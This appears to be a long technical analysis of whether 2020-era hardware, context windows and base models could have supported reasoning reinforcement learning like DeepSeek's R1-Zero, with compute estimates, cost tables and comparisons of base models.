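| September 2024 | o1-preview | 128,000 | 32,768, including the hidden chain of thought |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 128,000 | None in the published weights |

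The company that sells access to a model chooses its output limit, so OpenAI's own researchers could have let GPT-4 Turbo write longer rollouts in training than customers could request. The context window is therefore the relevant limit for RL. In OpenAI's models, the big jump in window size came in March 2023 with the larger version of GPT-4, whose 32,768 tokens equal the rollout cap that DeepSeek used for most of R1-Zero's training. Later increases have mattered more for reading long documents than for RL.

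### Enough length to learn at all

A model can learn something from RL with a context window much smaller than GPT-3's. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published TinyZero, a small reproduction of R1's training method. They trained models on Countdown, a game of combining a few numbers to reach a target. Given 4, 6 and 9 and a target of 30, for example, 4 × 9 − 6 works. The published training script caps each response at 1,024 tokens. A model with 500 million parameters learned only to guess once and stop. Models with 1.5 billion parameters or more learned to try a combination, check it and revise it, and scored much higher.

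Logic-RL (February 2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on about 5,000 puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The average response grew from about 500 tokens to about 2,000. The model's score on past AIME problems rose by 125%, although the training set contained no contest mathematics. Responses of that length would fit in Llama 2's context window but not quite in GPT-3's.

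*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) covers a wider range of base models, including several from outside the Qwen family that started from low scores. All of them improved substantially after training on just 8,000 problems, and for most the responses grew longer in a useful way. The paper also compared a model before and after RL, allowing up to 128 attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. The trained model stayed 13 to 30 percentage points ahead. If RL had only taught the model to put its best existing answer first, the base model should have caught up as the number of attempts grew.

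In some unstable runs in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, models repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, which raised the average response length without adding any reasoning. An increase in both length and accuracy during training is therefore weak evidence that longer responses caused the improvement.

Some teams keep the window short at first. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes RL on Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The window started at 2,048 tokens, the same as GPT-3's, and gradually widened to 24,576 over a run of at most about 700 steps. The short start kept responses from growing too long and made training faster. A laboratory with a 2,048-token model could have run the first stage of this schedule, though with a much weaker base model than Qwen3.

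The window of 2020 was therefore long enough for reasoning RL to begin, and to improve a model on short problems.

### Enough length to backtrack

Whether a context window is long enough for backtracking depends on how many attempts at a problem fit in it. An attempt at a Countdown puzzle takes a few dozen tokens, so a model can make many within TinyZero's 1,024 tokens. A step-by-step solution to a school word problem might take 150 tokens, which would allow a dozen attempts in the space GPT-3 had left after the prompt.

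Contest mathematics takes more tokens. On problems from 93 competitions held in 2024, GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens on average and solved 24.7%, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Only two full attempts of that length would fit in GPT-3's remaining 1,926 tokens, which is barely enough for a model to fail, notice the mistake and start again. Five would fit in the roughly 4,000 tokens that Ross Taylor's team had with Llama 2, but their model never learned to backtrack.

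A large window also did not produce the behaviour quickly. DeepSeek's researchers counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in R1-Zero's responses and found that their combined frequency rose five- to sevenfold over the course of training. The word "wait" hardly appeared early on, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The model could write up to 32,768 tokens throughout the first 8,200 steps, so for thousands of steps it had room to reconsider its work but seldom did so in these words.

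DeepSeek's failures with smaller models also show that a longer context window helps only models that can use it. The company first tried RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one. As their responses got longer, both tended to repeat themselves, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve.

However, DeepSeek did get results from another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math, which was trained specifically for mathematics. After about 10,000 steps of RL, it solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. DeepSeek chose it because it came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so its pretraining data could not have included text copied from a reasoning model. This makes it a cleaner test than most 2025 experiments, whose base models may have seen such text.

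In 2020, short context windows would have made backtracking hard to learn on contest problems, but they would not have prevented models from learning it on easier ones. A team that saw backtracking work on puzzles or school mathematics would have had a reason to extend the context window.

### Enough length to match o1

Long chains look much more important for high scores on hard problems. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training as its responses grew steadily longer. The final R1 model solved 61.8% of the 2024 competition problems and used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, with fewer than 7,000 on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-3's context window could not have held a typical R1 chain.

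At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek raised the cap on rollouts from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and response length jumped. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the jump to the change. The old cap had plausibly cut off the longest attempts before they reached an answer. DeepSeek did not continue a second run under the old cap for comparison, but a sudden jump at the step where the cap changed is better evidence that the longer cap helped than accuracy and response length rising together for thousands of steps.

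Moonshot AI reached a similar conclusion with Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model released in the same month as R1. It ran RL with context windows of up to 128,000 tokens and found that performance kept improving as responses got longer. The model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, and Moonshot listed long context among the key ingredients. It also found that a smaller model with long chains of thought could match a larger one with short chains, though the larger model used its tokens more efficiently.

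Spreading the same number of tokens across many short answers works much less well. Taking the majority vote over 64 answers to each AIME 2024 problem raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. At around 700 tokens per answer, this used about 45,000 tokens per problem, several times what R1 typically used to reach 79.8%. DeepSeek's explanation is that separate answers can't build on one another.

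One analyst of AI scaling argued in October 2025 that most of the improvement from a base model to an RL-trained reasoning model comes from longer chains of thought. In the analyst's account, the RL-trained model does somewhat better when both models write chains of the same length, but RL also lets the model make productive use of a chain about 30 times as long, which contributes much more.

The analyst supports this with charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. Using 100 times as many tokens per answer raises a model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for RL raises it only from about 33% to 66%. On this reading, ten times as much RL improves scores about as much as three times as many tokens, and comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5 roughly fit that ratio.

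The estimate is uncertain. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, so the analyst had to infer that they span a factor of 100. The analyst also attributes the gain to longer chains, but a base model can't use the extra length until RL has taught it how, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Taken at face value, the rule gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy a model would lose with a short window. Going from 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in tokens is a gain of 30 percentage points per factor of ten. If a model like R1 had to average 1,000 tokens instead of 8,793, it would lose about 28 points by this rule, lowering R1's score on the 2024 competition problems from 61.8% to about 34%. That is far below o1's level but still above GPT-4o's 24.7%.

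Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty directly in *The Markovian Thinker*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ordinary RL under a cap of 8,000 tokens, and it scored 5.5% lower than a version that could think for 24,000 tokens in a different way. The rule would predict a drop of about 14 points for a threefold difference. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a cap is not an average and the model was small, but the result suggests that a cap of 8,000 tokens lowers accuracy somewhat without ruining the training. GPT-4's basic version already had a window of that size.

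### Reasoning in short chunks

The version with 24,000 tokens never had more than about 8,000 in its context at once. Aghajohari and colleagues call their method Delethink, because it deletes most of the earlier thinking at regular intervals:

1. The model reads the problem and thinks for up to 8,000 tokens, as usual.
2. If it hasn't finished, the software clears the context. It builds a new prompt from the problem, the first 100 tokens of the original response (which often contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens of the latest chunk.
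3. The model continues from there for up to 4,000 new tokens, and the software repeats the second step.
4. After five chunks, or earlier if the model finishes, a program checks the answer. Every chunk gets the same reward.

The total is 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens. The software copies the last tokens of each chunk into the next word for word, without asking for a summary, so RL rewards the model for restating, near the end of each chunk, whatever it will need later. An earlier method, InftyThink, has the model write a summary after each stretch of reasoning and continue from that summary alone. Its developers taught this format with a specially constructed dataset, whereas in Delethink the model learns through RL what to carry forward.

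Aghajohari and colleagues compared Delethink with ordinary RL at the same 24,000-token budget. Both runs trained for 1,000 steps on about 40,000 contest problems, using eight H100 GPUs. Delethink scored higher on three sets of contest problems. On science questions and coding, which were not part of the training, it matched or slightly outperformed ordinary RL.

Delethink also took less compute. With ordinary attention, a chain of 24,000 tokens requires about 288 million comparisons between tokens per head, while five chunks of 8,000 require 160 million. For a 96,000-token chain, the figures are about 4.6 billion without chunking and 0.74 billion with it. Each training step took 215 seconds with Delethink and 249 with ordinary RL. Generation was faster because the KV cache stayed small, but the update step was slightly slower because the model processes most tokens twice, once when it writes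 them and again as part of the next prompt. For chains averaging over 90,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 H100-months with Delethink and 27 without.

The smallest chunks tested were 2,000 tokens, close to the size of GPT-3's context window. With 4,000-token chunks and the same total budget, the model did slightly worse than with 8,000. With 2,000-token chunks, and half of each chunk carried over to the next, it started from a much lower score and stayed behind throughout, but it still improved on the model it started from. A chain of 24,000 tokens takes 23 of these chunks. They would have to be slightly shorter to fit GPT-3's window, because the problem and the opening tokens also take up space.

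The method suits problems where a short record of progress is enough to continue, and fails where the model needs everything it has written. Aghajohari and colleagues looked for such a failure in crosswords, where the model has to remember the words it has already filled in. Two large reasoning models, reasoning in chunks without extra training, did about as well as usual on 7-by-7 puzzles but worse on 14-by-14 ones.

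Delethink does not require any hardware or software from after 2020. In September 2021, OpenAI published a system that worked around GPT-3's context window in a similar way. It summarised whole books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries, using models from the GPT-3 family that OpenAI had trained partly on human feedback. OpenAI therefore had the idea of splitting a long task into pieces that fit the window, though it applied the idea to reading and not to reasoning.

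### The long reasoner upstream

Delethink started from a model that had already learned to reason in long chunks, so it does not show that a laboratory could have produced the first reasoning model in short ones. DeepSeek made the starting model by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. It had R1 write solutions, collected about 800,000 training examples in all, and used them to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a window of 32,768 tokens. The mathematics examples averaged 6,094 tokens. Before any RL of its own, the small model scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, about three times GPT-4o's score.

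Aghajohari and colleagues attribute part of their success to this starting point. Without further training, the distilled model did about as well in 8,000-token chunks as with its full context, so RL began with plenty of correct chunked solutions to reinforce. The larger models they tested, with 30 and 120 billion parameters, also kept most of their accuracy in 16,000-token chunks, but they too had already been trained to reason. A base model from 2020 would have lacked that training, and most of its early rollouts might have earned no reward.

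DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by RL alone, for over 10,000 steps with rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens, and another of the same size by distillation from R1. The RL-only model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and the distilled one 72.6%. Because the upstream model can contribute this much, results from a model that starts out distilled are little evidence of how far RL would get from scratch.

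Aghajohari and colleagues suggest why reasoning in chunks might work without starting from a model already trained to reason at length. People reason in roughly this way, they suggest, writing down the results they need and forgetting the rest, and models learn the pattern from human text. They also point out that 8,000 tokens is about 20 textbook pages, more than most arguments need. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it on a base model.

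A laboratory in 2020 would have had to train long reasoning in stages. It could have run ordinary RL within 2,048 tokens on easy problems until the model started to check its own work, and then moved to harder problems in chunks. The staged window schedule for Qwen3 and TinyZero's results suggest that the first stage would work with a good enough base model, and Delethink suggests the same for the second. No single experiment has yet combined both stages starting from a model with no long reasoning in its training history.

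## What a 2020 stack could have generated

Reasoning RL needs a long enough context window and billions of generated tokens. Whether a lab could have generated enough tokens in 2020 depends on how many the training required, how many rollouts fit in the lab's GPU memory, and how fast the GPUs could decode them.

The estimate covers GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model that OpenAI trained to the same design and described in the same paper. The smaller model has the same number of layers and heads and the same width as Llama-2 7B. The hardware is either Nvidia's V100 with 32 GB of memory or the first A100, which had 40 GB and came out in May 2020. The software uses static batching and a KV cache, and it stores the weights and cache at 16 bits per number.

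### How many rollouts fit in memory

GPT-3's weights take 350 GB at 16 bits, so the model has to be split across many GPUs. *DeepSpeed Inference* (Aminabadi, Rajbhandari et al., 2022) ran a model of this size on sixteen 40 GB A100s, or two standard eight-GPU servers. Those GPUs have 640 GB of memory in total, which leaves 290 GB for caches. At 4.72 MB of cache per token, an 8,192-token GPT-3 rollout needs 38.7 GB.

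| Model and GPUs | Memory left for caches | Rollouts of 2,048 tokens | Rollouts of 8,192 tokens | Rollouts of 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on sixteen V100s | 162 GB | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-3 on sixteen A100s | 290 GB | 30 | 7 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion on one V100 | 18.6 GB | 17 | 4 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion on one A100 | 26.6 GB | 24 | 6 | 1 |

These counts are slightly too high because they leave no working memory. Both models had context windows of 2,048 tokens, so the last two columns also assume that the laboratory had lengthened the windows.

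A model can run on a GPU too small to hold all its weights. Aminabadi and colleagues ran a 530-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB GPU by keeping the weights in the computer's ordinary memory or on disk and copying each layer to the GPU when needed. This works well for processing long prompts in large batches, but in decoding the GPU would have to copy all the weights again for every step. Over a 32 GB-per-second connection, the fastest standard link of the time, GPT-3's weights take 11 seconds to copy, so a rollout of 8,192 tokens would take about 25 hours.

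### Speed limits set by memory bandwidth

As with Llama-2 7B, the maximum number of decoding steps per second is the GPUs' combined memory bandwidth divided by the total size of the weights and caches they read at each step.

If GPT-3 runs on sixteen A100s with seven rollouts, each halfway through its 8,192 tokens, the weights take up 350 GB and the caches 7 × 19.3 GB, for a total of 485 GB. Each step reads all of this and generates one token per rollout. Together the GPUs can read 24.9 TB per second, which allows 51 steps per second. That is 359 tokens per second in total, or 22 per GPU.

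The next table repeats the calculation with as many rollouts as fit in memory, all running to their full length. It includes the 2022 H100, with 80 GB, for comparison.

| Maximum tokens per second per GPU | V100 (0.90 TB/s) | A100, 40 GB (1.56 TB/s) | H100 (3.35 TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2,048 tokens | 34 | 94 | 395 |
| GPT-3, 8,192 tokens | 8.4 | 22 | 99 |
| GPT-3, 32,768 tokens | 2.1 | 3.6 | 25 |
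| 6.7 billion, 2,048 tokens | 680 | 1,420 | 4,450 |
| 6.7 billion, 8,192 tokens | 164 | 355 | 1,100 |
| 6.7 billion, 32,768 tokens | 41 | 71 | 257 |

Longer sequences slow inference more than older chips do. Going from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens makes GPT-3 on A100s 26 times slower per token, because the GPUs end up reading 350 GB of weights to produce a single token. At 8,192 tokens, GPT-3 uses only about 2.5% of the A100's computing power.

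### Measured speeds, then and now

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) puts the energy needed to generate 100 pages of text with GPT-3 on the order of 0.4 kWh, which allows a rough estimate of generation speed. At 500 words per page, 100 pages is about 67,000 tokens. A V100 draws 300 watts, or roughly 600 with its share of the rest of the server, so 0.4 kWh would run one V100 for 40 to 80 minutes. This implies 14 to 28 tokens per second per GPU, or 40% to 80% of the V100's bound of 34 tokens per second. These rates are rough because the energy figure is only approximate.

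In 2022, Aminabadi and colleagues reported a lower figure, 33% of the peak memory read rate, for a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its weights for each token) spread over 256 A100s. They regarded this as unprecedented, given how much the GPUs had to communicate. For a model of GPT-3's size on sixteen A100s, their software had 1.5 times the throughput of Nvidia's FasterTransformer, so earlier software left at least a third of the available speed unused. Their test generated only 50 tokens after each 512-token prompt, so it didn't measure how the software would have handled long rollouts. A good team in 2020 could plausibly have reached one-third to two-thirds of the bound.

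Current systems are far faster with DeepSeek's models. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, DeepSeek's service generates 14,800 tokens per second on each eight-GPU H800 server, or 1,850 per GPU. (The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between GPUs.) LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the developers of the SGLang inference engine, reports 22,300 tokens per second on each eight-GPU H100 server, or about 2,800 per GPU.

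Total throughput falls steeply when each sequence has to be fast. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports a peak of 1,376 tokens per second per GPU, but 116 when each user must receive 30 tokens per second and 74 when each must receive 50. These totals include the test's long prompts, so they are not comparable with the other two figures. In RL, the trade-off matters mainly for the last few rollouts of each round.

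### How many tokens R1-Zero needed

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. The run had 10,400 update steps with 512 rollouts each, which makes 5.3 million rollouts.

*DeepSeek-R1* plots response length over the run but does not state the average. In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Epoch AI read an average of about 4,000 tokens off this plot, with lengths rising to about 8,000 by the end. At an average of 4,000 tokens, the rollouts contain 21 billion tokens. The total would be 16 billion at an average of 3,000 and 43 billion at 8,000.

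People still cite a much larger figure of 2 trillion tokens. Epoch AI calculated it in January 2025, before DeepSeek had published its batch size, by assuming 65,536 rollouts per step as in DeepSeek's earlier work. Epoch AI called this assumption the biggest source of uncertainty in its estimate. DeepSeek actually used 512 rollouts per step, 128 times fewer.

On the 21-billion-token estimate, each GPU averaged 58 tokens per second over the whole run, about 3% of the rate in DeepSeek's public service. The update step accounts for some of the difference, but waiting for the longest rollouts probably accounts for more. A round of 8,192 rollouts gave each GPU only 16. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which Epoch AI says DeepSeek served R1, an average rollout takes 80 seconds and one that reaches the 32,768-token cap takes 11 minutes. The average round lasted 18 minutes, including updates.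 *DeepSeek-R1* reports that speculative decoding reduced the completion time of the longest rollouts.

At the rate of DeepSeek's service, generating 21 billion tokens would take about 3,200 GPU-hours. R1-Zero's GPU-hours therefore measure what one successful team used, not the minimum needed to generate that many tokens on modern equipment.

### GPU-hours for the same number of tokens

Converting the bandwidth limits into GPU-hours takes three assumptions:

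- **Tokens.** The laboratory generates 21 billion tokens, as R1-Zero did. If the window is short, it divides them among more rollouts.
- **Bandwidth.** The GPUs reach one-third to two-thirds of the bound, which multiplies the hours by 1.5 to 3.
- **Static batching.** In the earlier example with one long rollout in eight, empty slots cost a factor of 2.4 with careful software and nearly 6 with careless software. The estimate uses 2 to 4.

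Together, the last two multiply the ideal number of hours by 3 to 12. At 32,768 tokens, only one rollout fits at a time, so no slots are wasted and the factor is 1.5 to 3.

| A100-hours to generate 21 billion tokens | At the bandwidth limit | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, rollouts up to 2,048 tokens | 63,000 | 190,000 to 750,000 |
| GPT-3, up to 8,192 | 260,000 | 0.8 to 3.2 million |
| GPT-3, up to 32,768 | 1.6 million | 2.4 to 4.9 million |
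| 6.7 billion, up to 2,048 | 4,200 | 13,000 to 50,000 |
| 6.7 billion, up to 8,192 | 17,000 | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| 6.7 billion, up to 32,768 | 83,000 | 125,000 to 250,000 |

On V100s, the 8,192-token rows would be between two and three times higher.

A laboratory with a 6.7-billion-parameter model and rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens would have used between half and twice as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, on older and cheaper chips. GPT-3 would have needed 8 to 32 times as many.

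GPT-3's pretraining is a better measure of how much compute a laboratory could use in 2020. It took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Dao measured roughly 140 trillion operations per second on an A100 without FlashAttention. At 100 to 140 trillion operations per second, the pretraining would take 620,000 to 870,000 A100-hours. Generating the rollouts for GPT-3 with an 8,192-token cap would therefore have taken one to five times as much A100 time as pretraining the model.

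The update step adds less compute. One forward and backward pass over 21 billion tokens takes about 62,000 A100-hours for GPT-3, or 250,000 if long texts and older attention code make it four times slower.

Small models can write long rollouts. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, tested two 1.5-billion-parameter models after RL with right-or-wrong rewards. Across nine sets of mathematics problems, the more accurate version of one model averaged about 6,800 tokens per response, and that of the other about 11,400. A 7-billion-parameter coding model averaged 3,000 to 5,300. Both mathematics models were trained from models that already reasoned at length, so a 2020 model might have written less. Still, a 2,048-token window would have cut off many of these responses, and an 8,192-token cap a good share of the longest ones.

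A lab might also have needed far fewer tokens. According to Epoch AI, the RL stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, lasted 90 steps and generated about 460 million tokens, a forty-sixth of the estimate for R1-Zero. Generating that many tokens at the 6.7-billion-parameter model's speed with an 8,192-token cap would take 1,100 to 4,300 A100-hours. However, Microsoft had already trained the model on reasoning text from o3-mini, which nobody had in 2020. By contrast, Nvidia used 140,000 H100-hours to train its 253-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron Ultra to reason with RL, and that model had also learned from another model's reasoning.

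### Chips, engine and model design

GPT-3 on A100s with an 8,192-token cap generates about 4 tokens per second per GPU, taking the midpoint of the likely range. DeepSeek's service generates 1,850, about 500 times as many.

| Source of the gap | Approximate factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 4.4 | An H100 has 2.2 times the bandwidth of the 40 GB A100, and its larger memory doubles the benefit by allowing bigger batches |
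| Engine | 5 | The middle of the 3.3 to 8 estimated earlier for continuous batching and paged attention |
| Model design and everything else | 23 | What remains |

The chips factor doesn't show whether the disputed software was necessary. DeepSeek's experience suggests that the newest chips weren't necessary. It ran its preparatory experiments on A100s, with a model of about 30 billion parameters, and scaled up to R1-Zero because the results were promising.

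The largest factor is a remainder, so it also includes any error in the other two. Differences between the two models still explain much of it. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but, as a mixture of experts, uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so GPT-3 does nearly five times as much arithmetic per token. DeepSeek-V3 also has a far smaller cache. Even if all 16 rollouts on one of R1-Zero's GPUs had reached 32,768 tokens, their caches would have taken 37 GB, less than half of the GPU's memory. GPT-3 would need sixteen A100s for one such rollout.

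With so little cache to read, decoding speed depends on arithmetic. Epoch AI calculates that attention in DeepSeek-V3 requires as much arithmetic as the model's weights at about 5,000 tokens of context, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B, and describes the model as unusual because arithmetic limits it on long texts. Results on the H20, a chip Nvidia weakened to meet US export rules, suggest that arithmetic is not the only limit. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H800's computing power at 16 bits, but in LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) it generated 5,700 tokens per second per eight-GPU server, more than a third of the rate of DeepSeek's H800s.

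Engine and model design are not fully separate, because some engine techniques work only with some designs. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that a server's throughput rises as engineers spread a model's experts over more servers. This technique does not apply to GPT-3, which has no experts.

A lab could have closed much of this gap in 2020 by changing the model. With multi-query attention, which was already public, the sixteen A100s could have held about 720 rollouts of 8,192 tokens instead of 7. Arithmetic speed would then have become the limit. GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations per token, so an A100 at its peak of 312 trillion operations per second could generate 890 tokens per second. At a third of that speed, and with the same allowance for static batching, 21 billion tokens would take 40,000 to 80,000 A100-hours. That is less than R1-Zero's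 total, but the estimate assumes that the redesigned model would have trained well.

Design matters less for the small model. The chip accounts for a factor of about 3, the engine for the same factor of 3.3 to 8, and fewer KV heads for a factor of 4.

### Reinforcement learning that laboratories did run

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied reinforcement learning (RL) from human feedback to language models. They asked people which of several responses was best, trained a reward model to predict their choices, and used RL to raise the predicted score. Their language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, wrote continuations of 24 tokens and summaries of up to 75. People preferred the continuations from a model trained with 5,000 comparisons to the original's 86% of the time.

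Stiennon and colleagues moved to models with up to 6.7 billion parameters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Their models summarised Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Training the largest with RL on 1 million rollouts took about 320 GPU-days, and the paper lists this compute requirement among its limitations.

Generating the summaries can account for only a small part of that compute. One million summaries contain at most 48 million tokens, which would have taken about 130 GPU-hours at 100 tokens per second per GPU, under 2% of the total. The rest of the process was much more compute-intensive than DeepSeek's. Each summary came with a post padded to 512 tokens, so the GPUs processed about 560 tokens to learn from at most 48. They went over each batch four times and also trained a separate 6.7-billion-parameter value model that predicted the reward. DeepSeek made one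 pass and had no value model.

These figures give an independent check on the compute needed for the update step. If 7,680 GPU-hours covered 560 million tokens, 21 billion tokens would take 290,000 GPU-hours at the same rate. Dropping the value model and three of the four passes cuts this to about 37,000. That is several times the theoretical minimum for a model of this size, but still less than the low estimate for generation with an 8,192-token cap. The team also found that storing weights at 32 bits improved RL. With 32-bit weights, the 40 GB A100 would have held 12 rollouts of 2,048 tokens instead of 24, though rollout software could still have used a 16-bit copy.

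InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in early 2022, extended the method to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and is the closest precedent for reasoning RL on a large model.

| | Model size | Longest response | Rollouts | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, 2020 | 6.7 billion | 48 tokens | 1 million | At most 48 million |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 175 billion | 1,000 tokens | 256,000 | At most 256 million |
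| R1-Zero, 2025 | 671 billion, 37 billion used per token | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 | 5.3 million | About 21 billion |

OpenAI reported that InstructGPT's RL took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. OpenAI published these results before FlashAttention, Orca or vLLM existed, so RL on a model of GPT-3's size with responses of several hundred tokens did not require any of them. R1-Zero generated at least 80 times as many tokens as InstructGPT, in rollouts that could be over 30 times as long.

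### Impossible, costly and feasible cases

The costs below cover generation and the update step for one run, and assume $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek used for its H800s. Renting an A100 in 2020 cost more than that, but a laboratory with its own cluster might have paid less.

| Case in 2020 | Cost of one run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as released, rollouts over 2,048 tokens | None possible | Impossible, because the model has no later positions |
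| GPT-3 with a longer window, up to 32,768 tokens | $5 million to $10 million | Possible on paper, but out of reach as a research project |
| GPT-3 with a longer window, up to 8,192 tokens | $1.7 million to $7 million | Costly, at one to five times the price of pretraining |
| GPT-3 within its own window | $0.5 million to $2 million | Affordable for a large laboratory |
| GPT-3 redesigned with multi-query attention, up to 8,192 tokens | $0.2 million to $0.7 million | Feasible, if the redesign worked |
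| 6.7 billion parameters, up to 8,192 tokens | $0.1 million to $0.5 million | Feasible |

The case with the longest rollouts has problems beyond its price. GPT-3 would have needed 131,000 A100s to decode all 8,192 rollouts of one DeepSeek round at once. With fewer GPUs, some rollouts would have to queue, and each one that reached the length cap would take 14 to 28 minutes to generate.

These estimates are for a single successful run, and research also involves many failed ones. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI. If they were V100s, generating the rollouts for one GPT-3 run with an 8,192-token cap would have occupied the whole machine for 9 to 35 days, and ten such runs would have taken between three months and a year. Ten runs with the 6.7-billion-parameter model would have taken 5 to 18 days.

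## Whether newer infrastructure rescues older base models

A laboratory with a 6.7-billion-parameter model could have generated enough rollouts in 2020, but the model might have learned little from them. One way to find out is the test suggested earlier, training an old or weak base model with today's engines and context windows. The model should learn to reason at length if infrastructure was the obstacle, but not if the base model was.

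History alone can't show whether newer infrastructure rescues older base models, because weak models were mostly trained with slow software and strong models with fast software. Researchers have since partly addressed this by training several base models on identical software.

### Ross Taylor's Llama 2 experiment

Before Meta released Llama 2, Ross Taylor's team there had built Galactica, a 2022 language model for science. Galactica learned from examples to write its working between a pair of markers before it answered. Taylor then wanted to apply RL to the text between the markers. As he recalls in the talk by Taylor and Taylor, the team had only Llama 2 to work with, which had seen little good mathematics and had a window of about 4,000 tokens. The recipe had three parts:

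1. **More pretraining.** The team continued pretraining Llama 2 on mathematics and science.
2. **Checkable rewards.** It then trained the model with PPO, rewarding answers that a program could verify.
3. **A head start for the value model.** The team started PPO's value model, which predicts how well an unfinished solution will turn out, from a strong reward model that had already learned to judge solutions.

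Taylor says the recipe gave state-of-the-art results on mathematics and reasoning inside Meta, though the team never published them. But the model never learned to backtrack, and it did not do better when it thought for longer. R1's release shocked him because he felt his team had tried the same thing. In the talk he names three causes, and he puts better base models ahead of compute and longer context windows.

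He gave a slightly different list in Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI* (2025). He described o1 as essentially the RL he had been doing two years earlier, plus very good base models, the right infrastructure and enough experiments to find a recipe that worked. Both lists include strong base models, but only the 2025 list includes infrastructure.

His recollection doesn't show which of these causes was responsible, and he gives no model size, scores or number of training steps. The experiment also didn't test 2020 software, since Llama 2 came out more than a year after FlashAttention. A cleaner test is possible because Llama 2's weights are public and researchers have since extended its context window to 128,000 tokens. Someone could repeat the recipe with long rollouts and a current inference engine, which would leave the base model as the main limit.

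Shortly before o1, Taylor told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that his team had run one comparison that isolated the base model. The team sampled solutions from a Llama 2 model and used them to train reward models that started from different base models. The better the base model, the better the reward model judged solutions. Much of the ability to spot a mistake therefore came from pretraining. Backtracking probably depends on the same ability, because it requires recognizing that the first attempt failed.

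Like Meta, OpenAI waited for this behaviour. Hunter Lightman, who spent most of his first two and a half years there on mathematics, told Sequoia Capital that he had doubted he would ever see a language model backtrack. He first saw it in a run during o1's development, after the team had made several fixes to the method.

### Ten base models on the same software

*SimpleRL-Zoo* trained ten base models with the same RL method and rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens, four times GPT-3's context window. It matched problem difficulty and prompt style to each model. The table gives scores before and after RL for six of the models on school word problems (GSM8K), harder competition-style problems (MATH500) and the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

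| Base model | Year | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 21.2% → 75.0% | 4.2% → 15.8% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 39.7% → 79.2% | 13.6% → 23.0% | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 2024 | 28.4% → 78.5% | 19.4% → 39.6% | 0% → 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 88.2% → 91.7% | 64.6% → 78.2% | 3.3% → 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2024 | 92.9% → 95.9% | 68.6% → 82.4% | 10.0% → 36.7% |
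| Mistral Small 24B | 2025 | 78.6% → 92.0% | 43.6% → 70.6% | 3.3% → 16.7% |

Mistral 7B, the oldest model, more than tripled its score on school problems. Some of this gain probably came from learning to stop and state an answer, which weak base models often fail to do. On MATH500 it finished at 15.8%, below the 64.6% that Qwen2.5 7B scored before RL. The two models are about the same size and were trained with the same software, so the gap comes from pretraining.

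Mistral 7B didn't learn to reason at length either. Many of its responses were incoherent, mixed several languages, and ran to the length limit, and it rarely checked its work or backtracked throughout training. When the team gave it harder problems, its responses got longer but no more accurate, and training collapsed.

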